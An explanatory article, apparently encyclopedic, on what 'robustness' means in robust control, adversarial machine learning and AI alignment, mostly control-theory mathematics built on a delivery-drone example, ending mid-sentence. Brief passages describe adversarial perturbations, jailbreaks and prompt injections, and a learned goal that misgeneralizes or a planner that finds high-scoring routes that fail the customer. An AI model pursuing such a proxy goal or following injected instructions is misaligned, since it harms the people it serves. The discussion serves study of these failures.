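# What "robustness" means in robust control, adversarial machine learning and AI alignment

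## What a robustness claim says, and how three fields came to make it

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep some property when conditions differ from those its designers assumed. Three technical fields use the word in more exact senses. Robust control, a branch of control engineering, deals with controllers for aircraft, motors and other machines. These controllers must keep working when the designer's model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Adversarial machine learning studies what happens to the output of programs that learn from data when someone tampers with their input. AI alignment studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In that field, a robust system keeps pursuing the intended goal in situations it never encountered in training, or after it has become much better at finding ways to score well.

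Researchers have carried a good deal of mathematics between these fields. Whether a guarantee from one field still holds in another depends on what it originally covered, which is easy to overlook because all three fields use the word "robustness".

### One drone, three failures

Take a drone that delivers parcels to people's gardens.

Feedback keeps the drone in the air. Many times a second, sensors measure its height and tilt, a controller compares the measurements with their target values, and the rotors speed up or slow down to shrink the difference. Control engineers call the physical machine (here the drone with its parcel) the plant, and the designer's equations for it the nominal model. Suppose the nominal model assumes a one-kilogram parcel, but the actual parcel weighs three kilograms. Each correction now moves the drone less than the designer calculated. The drone may sag a little,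 or it may swing wider with every correction until it falls. Feedback inherently tolerates some error in the model, and Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, remarked that robustness "has always been the point of feedback". Engineers need to know how much error the feedback loop can tolerate.

The drone lands using a camera and a neural network, a program with many internal numbers that a training procedure has tuned on example pictures. The network labels each image "landing pad" or "something else". Somebody alters a few pixels, and the label flips, although a person would still see the same pad. Saying how small the alteration was requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues describe three common norms in *A.I. Robustness*. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists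 of numbers, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. A small bright sticker on the pad is a small change by L0 but a large one by L-infinity, while a faint haze over the whole picture is the reverse.

The drone's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward, a number the designer assigns to outcomes. Suppose the reward is 1 for every parcel that reaches its customer, and every customer in the training town has a red landing pad. "Go to the customer" and "go to the red pad" then earn the same reward on every training flight, so the reward doesn't favour either rule. The company then expands to a town where the pads are blue and a customer's neighbour has a red trampoline. This kind of difference between training and use is called a distribution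 shift. If the drone has learned to go to the red pad, it still flies well in the new town but delivers every parcel to the trampoline.

The red pads are a variation on a toy example from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). In that example, an agent trains in mazes where all the doors are red, and it may learn to seek either doors or red things. The two goals can be told apart only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The bad outcome is usually called goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skill in the new situation but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

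### The four parts of the claim

"The drone is robust" is, so far, not a claim anybody could check. It becomes one when the speaker supplies a preserved property (what stays the same), a set of allowed changes (what may vary), a standard (how reliably the property must hold across that set) and a source of the change (nature, an attacker, or the system's own search for high scores). With some invented figures, the drone's three cases come out like this:

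| | Heavy parcel (control) | Altered pixels (machine learning) | Red pads (alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preserved property** | Stable flight, within half a metre of the planned position | The label "landing pad" | Pursuit of the intended goal: delivery to the customer |
| **Set of allowed changes** | Any parcel from 0 to 3 kg, where the nominal model assumes 1 kg | Any image in which no pixel has moved by more than 2% of full brightness | New towns, new pad colours, a stronger route planner; seldom written down exactly |
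| **Standard** | Worst case | Worst case | Often unstated; an average over test flights is the easiest to measure |
| **Source of the change** | Nature (whatever customers order) | An attacker | Nature (the new town) and the drone's own search for reward |

People too often leave out the standard, even though it can determine whether a system counts as robust. A worst-case claim covers every member of the set. An average claim lets good cases make up for bad ones, and a high-probability claim permits failures up to some stated rate, say one flight in ten thousand. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how much results can differ between these standards. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, which made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Then they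 computed changes aimed at a particular network of the same kind. These changes had a standard deviation of about 0.06, some sixteen times smaller than the noise, and accuracy on the changed images was zero.

Control engineers have argued among themselves about whether to use the worst case or the average. Doyle contrasts two measures of how strongly a disturbance, such as wind, affects a controlled system. The H-infinity norm gives the largest factor by which the system can amplify the disturbance's energy. The H2 norm gives the variance of the output when the disturbance is white noise, which is random noise of equal strength at all frequencies. Wind does not adjust itself to the frequency at which a drone shakes most, and Doyle concedes that treating noise as an adversary would seem misguided on its own. Engineers accepted it because it let them handle both noise and errors in the model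 with a single norm, with some loss of performance.

An attacker, however, looks for the weak spot. So does a route planner that searches for high reward, even without malicious intent. The more routes it examines, the more likely it is to find one where the score is high and the customer gets nothing. A robustness claim should therefore state the source of the change. An average over ordinary flights is decent evidence about next week's ordinary flights, but weak evidence about changes selected for the damage they do or the score they earn.

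### Targets and modifiers

Philosophers of science have tried to say what all the uses of "robustness" in machine learning have in common. Tocchetti and colleagues, who began their survey with about 35,800 papers from 2012 to 2022, found the notion "ill-defined". They report a general definition under which a model's performance should not suffer much from errors in its parameters. That definition would be familiar to a control engineer, but the two main branches of the literature they identify, adversarial and natural robustness, both concern changes to the input.

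Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer the most developed account. In their terms a robustness *target* stays stable when something intervenes on a *modifier*. The target might be a model's performance in use, and the modifier the mix of data it meets there. Two further items make this definite: a domain, which lists the interventions that count, and a tolerance, which says how much movement in the target is acceptable. Write $T$ for the target, $M$ for the modifier, $D_M$ for the domain and $\alpha_T$ for the tolerance. The target is robust if, for all $m$ in $D_M$,

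$$d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T .$$

Here $d_T$ measures distance between values of the target, and $do(M)=m$ means that someone or something sets the modifier to $m$ rather than just observing that value.

Most of this definition matches the four parts. The target and its tolerance make up the preserved property ("within half a metre"), and the modifier and its domain make up the set of allowed changes. The definition has no separate term for the standard, but the words "for all" make it a worst-case claim over the domain. An average can still enter if the chosen target is average performance. The definition also omits the source of the change, but Freiesleben and Grote use it to organise the catalogue that follows, which separates natural shifts, adversarial shifts and shifts the model itself causes. Their example of the last is a lending model whose predictions lead applicants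 to change their behaviour. This is similar to a system's own search, but a lending model can change its own data without searching for anything.

Freiesleben and Grote's scheme does fit, and they take this as a reason to reject the suspicion that "robustness" is a vague term for unrelated phenomena. But a scheme this general would fit a great many things, and the methods that establish one claim can be useless for another claim of the same form.

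The alignment case also makes it harder to choose the target. If the target is the number of parcels delivered, a drone that crashes in the new town and a drone that serves the trampoline count as the same failure. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, objects to this kind of single score and proposes tracking capabilities and alignment separately, since a confused system may be preferable to a competent one with the wrong objective. Freiesleben and Grote could answer that the goal itself can be the target, but it would then have to be measured, and Mikulik admits to having no obvious way to do that.

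There is also a limit on how much robustness one can coherently ask for. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves this in several forms, the simplest of which needs only a fixed radius $\varepsilon$. Suppose that whenever the drone's network labels an image "landing pad", it gives the same label to every realistic image within $\varepsilon$ of that one. Suppose also that one can gradually morph a picture of a pad, which the network labels correctly, into a picture of a lawn, passing only through realistic images. If each step along the way is shorter than $\varepsilon$, the label carries over from each image to the next, so the network labels the lawn "landing pad" too. If such a path connects every pair of realistic images, the network must give that label to all of them or to none.

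One way to avoid this problem is to let the radius vary from image to image. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) do this in *Robust Classification in ML*, where they define a classification as robust at a point if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that point, however small. Hornischer considers the fixed radius too strong a requirement and the varying one too weak, and finds a probabilistic version more promising. In practice, the theorem means that anyone who gives a guarantee with a fixed radius has to state which inputs it covers, because any useful classifier has borderline cases.

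### How the three uses arose

Control theorists adopted the word "robust" after the leading design method of the early 1970s performed poorly on realistic problems. That method, LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control, computes the controller with the lowest average cost on the assumption that the nominal model is accurate. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, report that an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas, and that a study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended with a recommendation to patch the "pure" theory with common sense. They date the turn from optimality to robustness to 1975, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. E. J. Davison brought the term "robust" into control theory in 1976, and in the same year Safonov and Michael Athans applied "robustness" to stability margins,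 the amount of model error a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. George Zames introduced the H-infinity approach in 1981. Engineers had long cared about stability margins, but the mathematical treatment for systems with many interacting loops dates from the late 1970s.

Adversarial machine learning is usually dated from December 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues named their altered images "adversarial examples", but that date holds only for deep networks. By 2004 researchers had shown that a few well-chosen edits to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable, and Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call the later starting date a misconception. The early work also had real opponents, since spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and padding their messages with innocent ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*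 (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the image alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", where "small" gives the set of changes and "worst-case" the standard. With language models the field has partly returned to text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* is about jailbreaks and prompt injections, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions or to follow an outsider's instructions.

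In alignment, the meaning of "robustness" changed within about three years. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "robustness to distributional shift" among five research problems and gave the example of a cleaning robot whose office habits might be dangerous on a factory floor. They placed it among the cases where the designer has specified the correct objective but poor training data or an inadequate model causes harm, and they put wrong objectives under a separate heading. In February 2018, Garrabrant asked in *Robustness to Scale* whether a safety proposal would survive a change in the AI system's own level of capability, which adds capability to the set of allowed changes. By June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were calling a learned objective that matches the intended one only on the training data a "robustness problem", so the goal itself was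 now what had to be preserved. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey later included the goal in the term itself, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Not everyone followed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates robustness (safe operation in unfamiliar settings) from specification (behaviour that matches the designer's intentions), and the trampoline could go under either heading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps the 2016 division between robustness under changed conditions and having an appropriate objective.

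Some researchers have tried to connect the vocabularies. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) pairs particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems, so that methods for one can serve the other. In *Robust ML*, a set of slides that cites work from as late as 2023, the machine-learning researcher Mądry calls robust control theory "a powerful lens" for turning learned models into reliable components, and gives training against the worst small change to the input as an example. A limit on how much each pixel may change is easy to write down, but a deployed vision system also meets changes in the weather, the time of day and the colour of a ship's hull. Mądry questions whether anyone can explicitly specify those changes, and recommends monitoring and auditing instead of certification.

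## Robust control: stability and bounded error when the model is wrong

Mądry worries that nobody can write down all the changes a vision system will meet. This problem is milder in control, because an engineer usually has equations for the machine and can put a number on how far off they may be. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) therefore represents the allowed changes as a set of plants, one for every way the real machine might turn out. A robust controller keeps the preserved property, such as stability, for every plant in the set.

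The set usually has infinitely many members, so nobody can check them one at a time. The proofs instead rely on a theorem that uses only one fact about the model error, its size.

### Energy, gain and the H-infinity norm

A signal is a quantity that varies over time, such as the drone's height error or the command to its rotors. Its energy is

$$\|u\|_2^2=\int_0^\infty u(t)^2\,dt .$$

The name comes from electricity: if $u$ is the current through a one-ohm resistor, the integral is the energy that turns into heat. The size of the signal, $\|u\|_2$, is the square root of this. The gain of a system $S$, which turns an input $u$ into an output $S(u)$, is the largest ratio of output size to input size:

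$$\gamma(S)=\sup_{u\neq 0}\frac{\|S(u)\|_2}{\|u\|_2}.$$

Because of the square root, a system with a gain of 4 can multiply a signal's energy by 16.

For a stable linear system with fixed coefficients, engineers can read the gain off a plot. If the input is a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with its amplitude multiplied by some factor $|G(j\omega)|$. The plot of this factor against frequency is the frequency response, and its peak is the H-infinity norm:

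$$\|G\|_\infty=\sup_\omega |G(j\omega)| .$$

This peak equals the gain. By Parseval's theorem, a signal's total energy is the sum of its energy across frequencies, and the system multiplies the energy at each frequency by $|G(j\omega)|^2$. So no input can grow by more than the peak factor, but an input concentrated near the peak frequency can come arbitrarily close to it. If a drone's response to slow gusts is about as large as the gusts themselves, but it amplifies disturbances at two cycles per second fourfold, its gain is 4, even if the wind rarely varies at that frequency.

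### The small-gain theorem

Connect two systems in a loop, so that the output of each feeds the other, and let outside signals $r_1$ and $r_2$ enter at the two junctions. The signals going into the systems are then

$$e_1=r_1+S_2(e_2),\qquad e_2=r_2+S_1(e_1).$$

The small-gain theorem states that if both systems are stable, in the sense of having finite gains $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, and if $\gamma_1\gamma_2<1$, then the loop is stable too. The proof in LTH's *Lecture 5 — Input–output stability*, from the engineering faculty at Lund, takes three lines. Measure every signal only up to some time $T$, so that all the sizes are finite. Then

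$$\|e_1\|_T\le \|r_1\|_T+\gamma_2\|e_2\|_T\le \|r_1\|_T+\gamma_2\big(\|r_2\|_T+\gamma_1\|e_1\|_T\big),$$

and moving the $e_1$ terms to one side gives

$$\|e_1\|_T\le\frac{\|r_1\|_T+\gamma_2\|r_2\|_T}{1-\gamma_1\gamma_2}.$$

The denominator does not depend on $T$, so the bound still holds as $T$ goes to infinity. The same steps bound $e_2$. *Formal proof of the small-gain theorem by interactive theorem proving* (Jasim and Veres, 2020) contains a version of the proof that a computer has checked line by line.

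To use the theorem, let $S_1$ be the nominal loop, measured from the point where the model error enters, and let $S_2$ be the error itself. Suppose the nominal loop has a gain of 4. The loop then stays stable under any stable error with a gain below 0.25, because the product of the gains is below 1. With an error of gain 0.2, each trip round the loop leaves a signal at no more than 80% of its previous size, so the total can't exceed $1/(1-0.8)=5$ times what came in. With an error of gain 0.24, the loop is still stable, but the bound rises to 25 times. The guarantee can't extend to 0.25, because if the nominal loop multiplies by 4 and the error multiplies by 0.25, the loop equation becomes $e_1=r_1+e_1$, which has no solution unless $r_1$ is zero.

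The proof holds even if the error is nonlinear and nobody knows its equations. This is most of the theorem's appeal, although Safonov and Fan recall that until the mid-1970s control theorists regarded the theorem as an "exotic plaything" for specialists in nonlinear systems.

The small-gain theorem can fail to prove that a stable loop is stable, because it ignores the timing and sign of the feedback signal. In an example from LTH's lecture, the system $G(s)=2/(s+1)^2$, whose gain is 2, sits in a loop with negative feedback of strength $K$. The theorem proves stability only for $K$ below 1/2, yet the loop is stable for every $K$ from zero upwards. Feedback of strength 1/2 with the opposite sign would destabilise the loop, and the theorem has to allow for that case because it uses only the sizes of the gains.

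### From a model error to a test

To apply this to a real machine, the engineer has to turn "the model may be wrong" into a gain. Doyle and colleagues mostly work with relative errors. If $P$ is the nominal model, the real plant may be any

$$\tilde P=(1+\Delta W_2)P,$$

where $\Delta$ is an unknown stable system with a gain of at most 1, and the weight $W_2$ gives the largest relative error at each frequency. The error must also leave the number of the plant's own instabilities unchanged.

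The delivery drone's nominal parcel weighs 1 kg, but real parcels weigh up to 3 kg. If the drone itself weighs 3 kg, the model assumes a total of 4 kg, while the true total is between 3 and 6 kg. The same extra thrust accelerates a heavier drone less, so the real plant responds between $4/6$ and $4/3$ times as strongly as the model predicts. The relative error is at most one third, so $W_2=1/3$ is large enough.

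Next comes the gain of everything else in the loop. With a controller $C$, write $L=PC$ for one trip round the loop and $T=L/(1+L)$ for the response of the drone's actual position to its target position. Some algebra shows that the system wrapped around $\Delta$ is $-W_2T$, so the small-gain condition becomes

$$\|W_2T\|_\infty<1 .$$

The drone passes if the peak of $T$ is below 3. If the peak is 1.5, then $\|W_2T\|_\infty=0.5$, and the drone would tolerate any error smaller than twice the assumed one. In general, the margin is $1/\|W_2T\|_\infty$, just as the gain of 4 gave a limit of 0.25.

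Doyle and colleagues also prove the converse, that if $\|W_2T\|_\infty$ is 1 or more, some error in the set destabilises the loop. The test is therefore exact for this set, and any excess caution comes from the choice of set. Suppose the rotors respond with an unknown delay of up to a tenth of a second. Doyle and colleagues cover every such delay with the weight $W_2=0.21s/(0.1s+1)$. At a frequency of 1 radian per second, this weight allows for errors of 21%, although the delay causes at most 10%. Near 31 radians per second, the two figures are almost equal, at about 200%. The resulting controller guards against many plants that no delay could produce. Doyle and colleagues accept this because the set's simple shape makes the mathematics tractable.

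### Stable, but is it accurate?

A drone that sways two metres in every direction but never falls is robustly stable. *Robust performance* also requires the error to stay within its limit for every plant in the set.

The tracking error depends on $S=1/(1+L)$, the share of a change in the target that the drone fails to follow. The designer picks a second weight $W_1$, large at the frequencies where accuracy matters, and requires $|W_1S|<1$ at every frequency. Suppose that at its worst frequency the drone strays by 0.3 m with the nominal parcel, against a limit of 0.5 m, so $|W_1S|=0.6$, and that $|W_2T|=0.5$ there. The drone is accurate with the nominal parcel and stable with all the others. But a model error changes $S$ to $S/(1+\Delta W_2T)$, and the worst error in the set reduces the magnitude of the denominator to 0.5. The drone can then stray by 0.6 m, which exceeds the limit.

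Robust performance holds exactly when

$$|W_1S|+|W_2T|<1\quad\text{at every frequency}$$

and in the example the sum is 1.1. Since $S+T=1$, the designer can't make both terms tiny at the same frequency, and Bode's integral, a conservation law for feedback loops, restricts $S$ further across frequencies. Software can search for the controller that makes a chosen peak as low as possible, which is H-infinity design, and which one can also solve as a game between the controller and the disturbance.

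### Several errors at once

Real machines are wrong in several separate places. The drone's front rotor may be a little weak and its rear rotor a little strong. One can put both errors into a matrix $\Delta$, but only its diagonal entries can differ from zero, because a command to the front rotor does not turn the rear one. This is structured uncertainty, and a plain small-gain test throws the structure away. Suppose that at some frequency the rest of the loop is the matrix

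$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0.04&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its gain is 4, so the plain test tolerates errors only up to 0.25. The error of size 0.25 that breaks the loop, however, has an entry off the diagonal, and is physically impossible. With separate errors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ on the diagonal, the loop fails only when $1-0.16\,\delta_1\delta_2=0$, so at least one of them must reach 2.5. The true tolerance is ten times what the plain test gives. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define the general measure as

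$$\mu(M)=\frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta):\Delta\text{ has the given structure},\ \det(I-M\Delta)=0\}},$$

where $\bar\sigma(\Delta)$ is the gain of the error matrix. The smallest structured error that destabilises the loop therefore has size $1/\mu$, and here $\mu=0.4$. For a system that changes over time, the engineer computes $\mu$ at every frequency and looks at the peak. Exact values are hard to get, so the software that MathWorks sells computes an upper and a lower bound instead. The upper bound comes from rescaling the signals, which in this example turns both 4 and 0.04 into 0.4.

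The same tool also handles performance. Safonov and Fan credit Doyle, Wall and Stein with observing in 1982 that one can treat an accuracy requirement as an additional, fictitious model error. Robust performance with one actual error then becomes robust stability with two errors, the actual one and the fictitious one.

### Guarantees against bounded disturbances

Energy is an awkward measure of a steady wind, because a wind that never stops has infinite energy. For disturbances like this, engineers instead assume a bound on the size at each moment and prove that the system stays within some region.

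Let $e_k$ be the drone's distance from its planned path at step $k$. Suppose feedback removes a fifth of the distance at each step, while a gust adds up to 0.1 m in either direction:

$$e_{k+1}=0.8\,e_k+w_k,\qquad |w_k|\le 0.1 .$$

If the drone is within 0.5 m of its path now, then it is within $0.8\times0.5+0.1=0.5$ m at the next step, and the same holds at every later step. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is therefore an invariant set. This is true for any order of gusts, even the worst, and the argument doesn't use probabilities. *Real-Time Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance* (2026) uses a four-dimensional invariant set to bound how far a spacecraft can depart from its plan.

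Tube model predictive control uses the invariant set for planning. In ordinary model predictive control, a computer uses the nominal model to plan the next several moves within given limits, carries out the first move, and plans again. If the planned path runs along the edge of the allowed area, a gust can push the drone out, so the engineer tightens the limits beforehand. If the drone's corridor extends 3 m to either side, the planner may use only 2.5 m. The planner must also leave room for corrections. Removing a fifth of a 0.5 m error takes a move of 0.1 m, so if the drone can travel 1 m per step, the planner may use only 0.9 m. In flight, the computer plans a path within these tighter limits for an imaginary drone in still air, and the real drone carries out each planned move plus a correction. The real drone stays inside a tube of radius 0.5 m around the planned path, so it never breaks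 the original limits. The engineer tightens the limits only once, before flight, which adds almost nothing to the computation on board.

A tube of constant width is wider than necessary near the start of each plan, when gusts have had little time to act. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator, Linear and Robust Model* (2026) uses a tube that widens along the plan for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum. Its radius follows $\delta_{i+1}=0.815\,\delta_i+\delta_1$, which starts at $\delta_1$ and levels off at about 5.4 times that. In *Efficient Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC via Variables Restriction and Template Selection* (2025), the model may also vary from step to step within a known set, so the controller must move every state in one cross-section of the tube into the next for every such model and every disturbance.

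For nonlinear systems the usual notion is input-to-state stability, which Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, credit to Eduardo Sontag. A system with state $x$ and disturbance $w$ has this property if

$$|x(t)|\le \beta\big(|x(0)|,t\big)+\gamma\Big(\sup_{s\le t}|w(s)|\Big),$$

where $\beta$ fades to zero as time passes and $\gamma$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The system gradually forgets where it started, and what remains is in proportion to the disturbance, or at least bounded by a function of it. For the drone, $|e_k|\le 0.8^k|e_0|+5\max|w|$. Stability in still air does not imply this. The system $\dot x=-x+xw$ settles to zero when $w=0$, but a constant disturbance of $w=2$ turns it into $\dot x=x$, which grows without limit.

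A nonlinear system may amplify large signals more than small ones, so its gain $\gamma$ is a function of signal size instead of a single number. Jiang and colleagues prove a small-gain theorem for loops of two such systems, using a slightly weaker sense of stability. The condition is that applying both gain functions to any nonzero signal size $s$ gives a smaller size, $\gamma_1(\gamma_2(s))<s$. For constant gains, this reduces to $\gamma_1\gamma_2<1$.

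### Optimal regulators and their margins

Long before engineers described model uncertainty as a set of plants, they used two margins to measure how much a feedback loop could change and remain stable. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the strength of the loop can change before it becomes unstable. The phase margin is how many degrees of a cycle a sine wave going round the loop can shift before the loop becomes unstable. Doyle and colleagues warn that a small simultaneous change in gain and phase can destabilise a loop even when both margins are large, but the margins remain the standard quick check.

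The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), an optimal controller, does extremely well by this check. It minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort, assuming that sensors measure the plant's entire *state*, meaning every quantity needed to predict its future (for the drone, position, velocity, tilt and so on). According to Safonov and Fan, P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that the LQR tolerates a loss of half the gain, or any increase, in every control input at once, and Safonov and Athans added a tolerance of 60 degrees of phase the next year. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) lists the conditions: the weights must be positive, and the cost must contain no term that mixes state and control.

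For a single input, the reason is that optimality forces $|1+L(j\omega)|\ge1$ at every frequency, so $L$ stays outside the disc of radius 1 around −1 in the complex plane. A loop is on the brink of instability when $L$ equals −1, because a signal then returns from each trip around the loop unchanged and sustains itself. If the gain changes by a factor $k$, the critical value of $L$ becomes $-1/k$. For every $k$ above one half, that value lies between −2 and 0, inside the disc, so $L$ cannot reach it. A pure phase shift can destabilize the loop only if it rotates a point of $L$ with magnitude 1 onto −1. All points of magnitude 1 outside the disc are at least 60 degrees from −1, so a smaller shift cannot do this.

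Aircraft designers still rely on the guaranteed stability margins of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR with another design for suppressing wing rock, an unwanted rolling motion. The other design's margins were just as large at the gains tested, but the LQR's margins hold at every flight condition without a separate check. This guarantee applies at the actuators, not at the sensors. Adding a component that estimates disturbances left the actuator margins unchanged but limited the tolerable increase in the yaw-rate sensor's gain to a factor of about 40, which is still a high limit.

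The guarantee also depends on the controller acting continuously. Suppose the state grows tenfold between control actions, so that $x_{k+1}=10x_k+u_k$, and the weight on the state is close to zero. The optimal feedback is $u=-9.9x$, and the loop is stable only for gain factors between 0.91 and 1.11.

### Doyle's counterexample

Few machines have sensors that measure their entire state. In the 1970s, engineers usually added a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements and is optimal for a given noise model, and fed the estimate to the regulator. This combination is the LQG controller, whose disappointing trials on submarine and aircraft models set off the turn to robustness. In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, showed in a two-page note that the LQG controller has no guaranteed stability margin, even though both of its parts are optimal and the regulator alone has large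 margins.

Doyle's plant has two state variables and one sensor:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+mu+w,\qquad y=x_1+v .$$

Here $u$ is the control, $w$ is a random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$, $v$ is sensor noise of intensity 1, and $m$ is the strength of the actuator. The designer believes that $m=1$ and builds that value into the filter. The controller is designed to minimise the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$. The optimal regulator multiplies the sum of the estimates of $x_1$ and $x_2$ by $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$, and the optimal filter corrects each estimate by $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$ times the difference between the measurement and its prediction.

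The behaviour of the complete loop depends on a polynomial of degree four, and stability requires all its coefficients to be positive. Two of them contain $m$:

$$d+f-4+2(m-1)df>0,\qquad 1+(1-m)df>0 .$$

Solving for $m$ gives

$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}\;<\;m\;<\;1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

Both $d$ and $f$ are always greater than 4, so the range is never wider than 0.875 to 1.0625. An actuator 7% stronger than the model predicts therefore makes the loop unstable, whatever weights the designer picks. With $q=\sigma=10{,}000$, an actuator 0.01% stronger than predicted is enough. As $q$ and $\sigma$ grow further, both ends of the range approach 1.

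A large $q$ means that the design gives control effort little weight relative to state error, and a large $\sigma$ means that the designer assumes heavy disturbances. Doyle pointed out the irony that engineers of the time often increased both on purpose, as rules of thumb for making the loop less sensitive.

The LQR avoids this problem because it acts on the true state, which reflects the actual effect of a weak or strong actuator, and so corrects for it. The filter predicts the effect of each command using the nominal actuator strength. When the prediction is wrong, the filter uses its noise model to determine how to correct the state estimate. In Doyle's example, the only disturbance acts equally on both state variables, while an error in actuator strength acts directly on only the second, so the filter's correction goes in the wrong direction.

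In 2025 Sigurd Skogestad, who works on process control at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, recomputed the example in a letter to Doyle. He wanted to know why engineers hardly mention the problem any more, even though LQG is now used almost everywhere, repackaged in model predictive control. The table gives the results for $q=1$. The last column is the phase margin converted into the longest delay the loop can tolerate.

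| Controller | Lowest gain factor | Highest gain factor | Phase margin | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, full state measured | 0.47 | no limit | 61.8° | 0.27 s |
| LQG, Doyle's noise model, $\sigma=1$ | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9.0° | 0.13 s |
| LQG, Doyle's noise model, $\sigma=10^{12}$ | 0.90 | 1.0000002 | 18.4° | 0.25 s |
| LQG, disturbance at the actuator, $\sigma=1$ | 0.91 | 1.08 | 9.2° | 0.13 s |
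| LQG, disturbance at the actuator, $\sigma=10^{6}$ | 0.52 | 6.05 | 51.1° | 0.25 s |
| LQG, disturbance at the actuator, $\sigma=10^{12}$ | 0.47 | 167 | 61.4° | 0.27 s |
| PID controller with standard tuning | 0.33 | no limit | 46.1° | 0.08 s |

Skogestad was most struck that Doyle's example has poor margins for all weights, not only extreme ones. This is partly due to an unusual noise model. If the disturbance enters only where the actuator does, and the designer designs the filter as if that disturbance were very large, the LQG controller recovers nearly all of the LQR's margins. The filter then corrects its estimates as if prediction errors came from the actuator, which is where a gain error does originate. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise of this general kind in the 1978 note, and the technique became known as loop transfer recovery. It sacrifices some optimality because the filter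 no longer fits the real noise.

The PID controller, a simple design that reacts to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, did surprisingly well even though it is not an optimal controller, but it tolerates the shortest delay of the seven. The LQR is also sensitive to delay. When Skogestad raised $q$ to a million, the phase margin was still about 70 degrees, but the loop could tolerate a delay of only 0.0016 seconds.

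A particular LQG controller may still have a good margin, since Doyle proved only that no margin holds for all of them. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) gives a bound on how much model error a given LQG design tolerates. The bound is always positive but depends on the design, so the engineer has to check each case, as Doyle recommended. Skogestad makes a similar complaint about model predictive control, noting that most of its stability proofs assume perfect measurement of the whole state and no longer apply when the controller uses an estimator. Some versions of tube control work from partial measurements, but their tubes must also account for the estimation error.

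The problem still occurs in practice. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) designed a controller for LIGO's mirrors. Plain LQG gave the lowest possible noise, but the optimal solutions were so close to instability that a small change in the instrument could make the system unstable. They added an H-infinity condition to the LQG cost, which produced controllers with acceptable stability margins that the designer can adjust.

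Learning the controller from data doesn't avoid the difficulty either. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version of Doyle's example in which the optimal controller tolerates gain factors only from 0.9802 to 1.0007. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the extra cost that any algorithm incurs when it learns a controller from a fixed set of recordings. The bound grows with the sensitivity of the optimal cost to the model's parameters, and shrinks as the recordings determine those parameters more precisely. It is large for a variant of Doyle's plant, so a learner needs a lot of data there, even if the controller uses a longer history of measurements.

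### What the theory takes as given

Doyle's regulator was optimal for the objective Doyle wrote down, but that objective had no term for model error. Robust control accounts for model error, but the designer still has to choose the rest of the objective, and the theorems in this section do not determine that choice. MacMillan and McCuller constructed their objective by working out how much a given amount of control noise reduces the distance at which LIGO can detect merging neutron stars, and weighing that against the need to keep the mirrors aligned.

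The bound on the model error also comes from outside. Doyle and colleagues describe one way to get it, which is to measure the plant's frequency response many times, fit a nominal model, and choose $W_2$ large enough to cover every measurement. They say that covering everything the plant could ever do is obviously impossible, and they call the remaining step a "leap of faith". The proofs guarantee nothing when the error exceeds the bound, and around 1980 researchers at MIT showed that the standard adaptive controllers of the day could go unstable because of dynamics missing from their models. The drone's test covers parcels of up to 3 kg because somebody looked at the orders and chose that limit, and the drone would pass the test just as easily if it had been given the wrong delivery address.

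## Adversarial machine learning: worst-case changes to an input

A control engineer has only an approximate model of the plant, whereas someone defending an image classifier has the exact network but can't know in advance which images it will receive. The allowed changes are therefore to the input, and the preserved property is usually the label.

### Robustness at one input, and robust accuracy

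Choose an input $x$, a distance $d$ and a radius $\varepsilon$. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a classifier $f$ $\varepsilon$-robust at $x$ if

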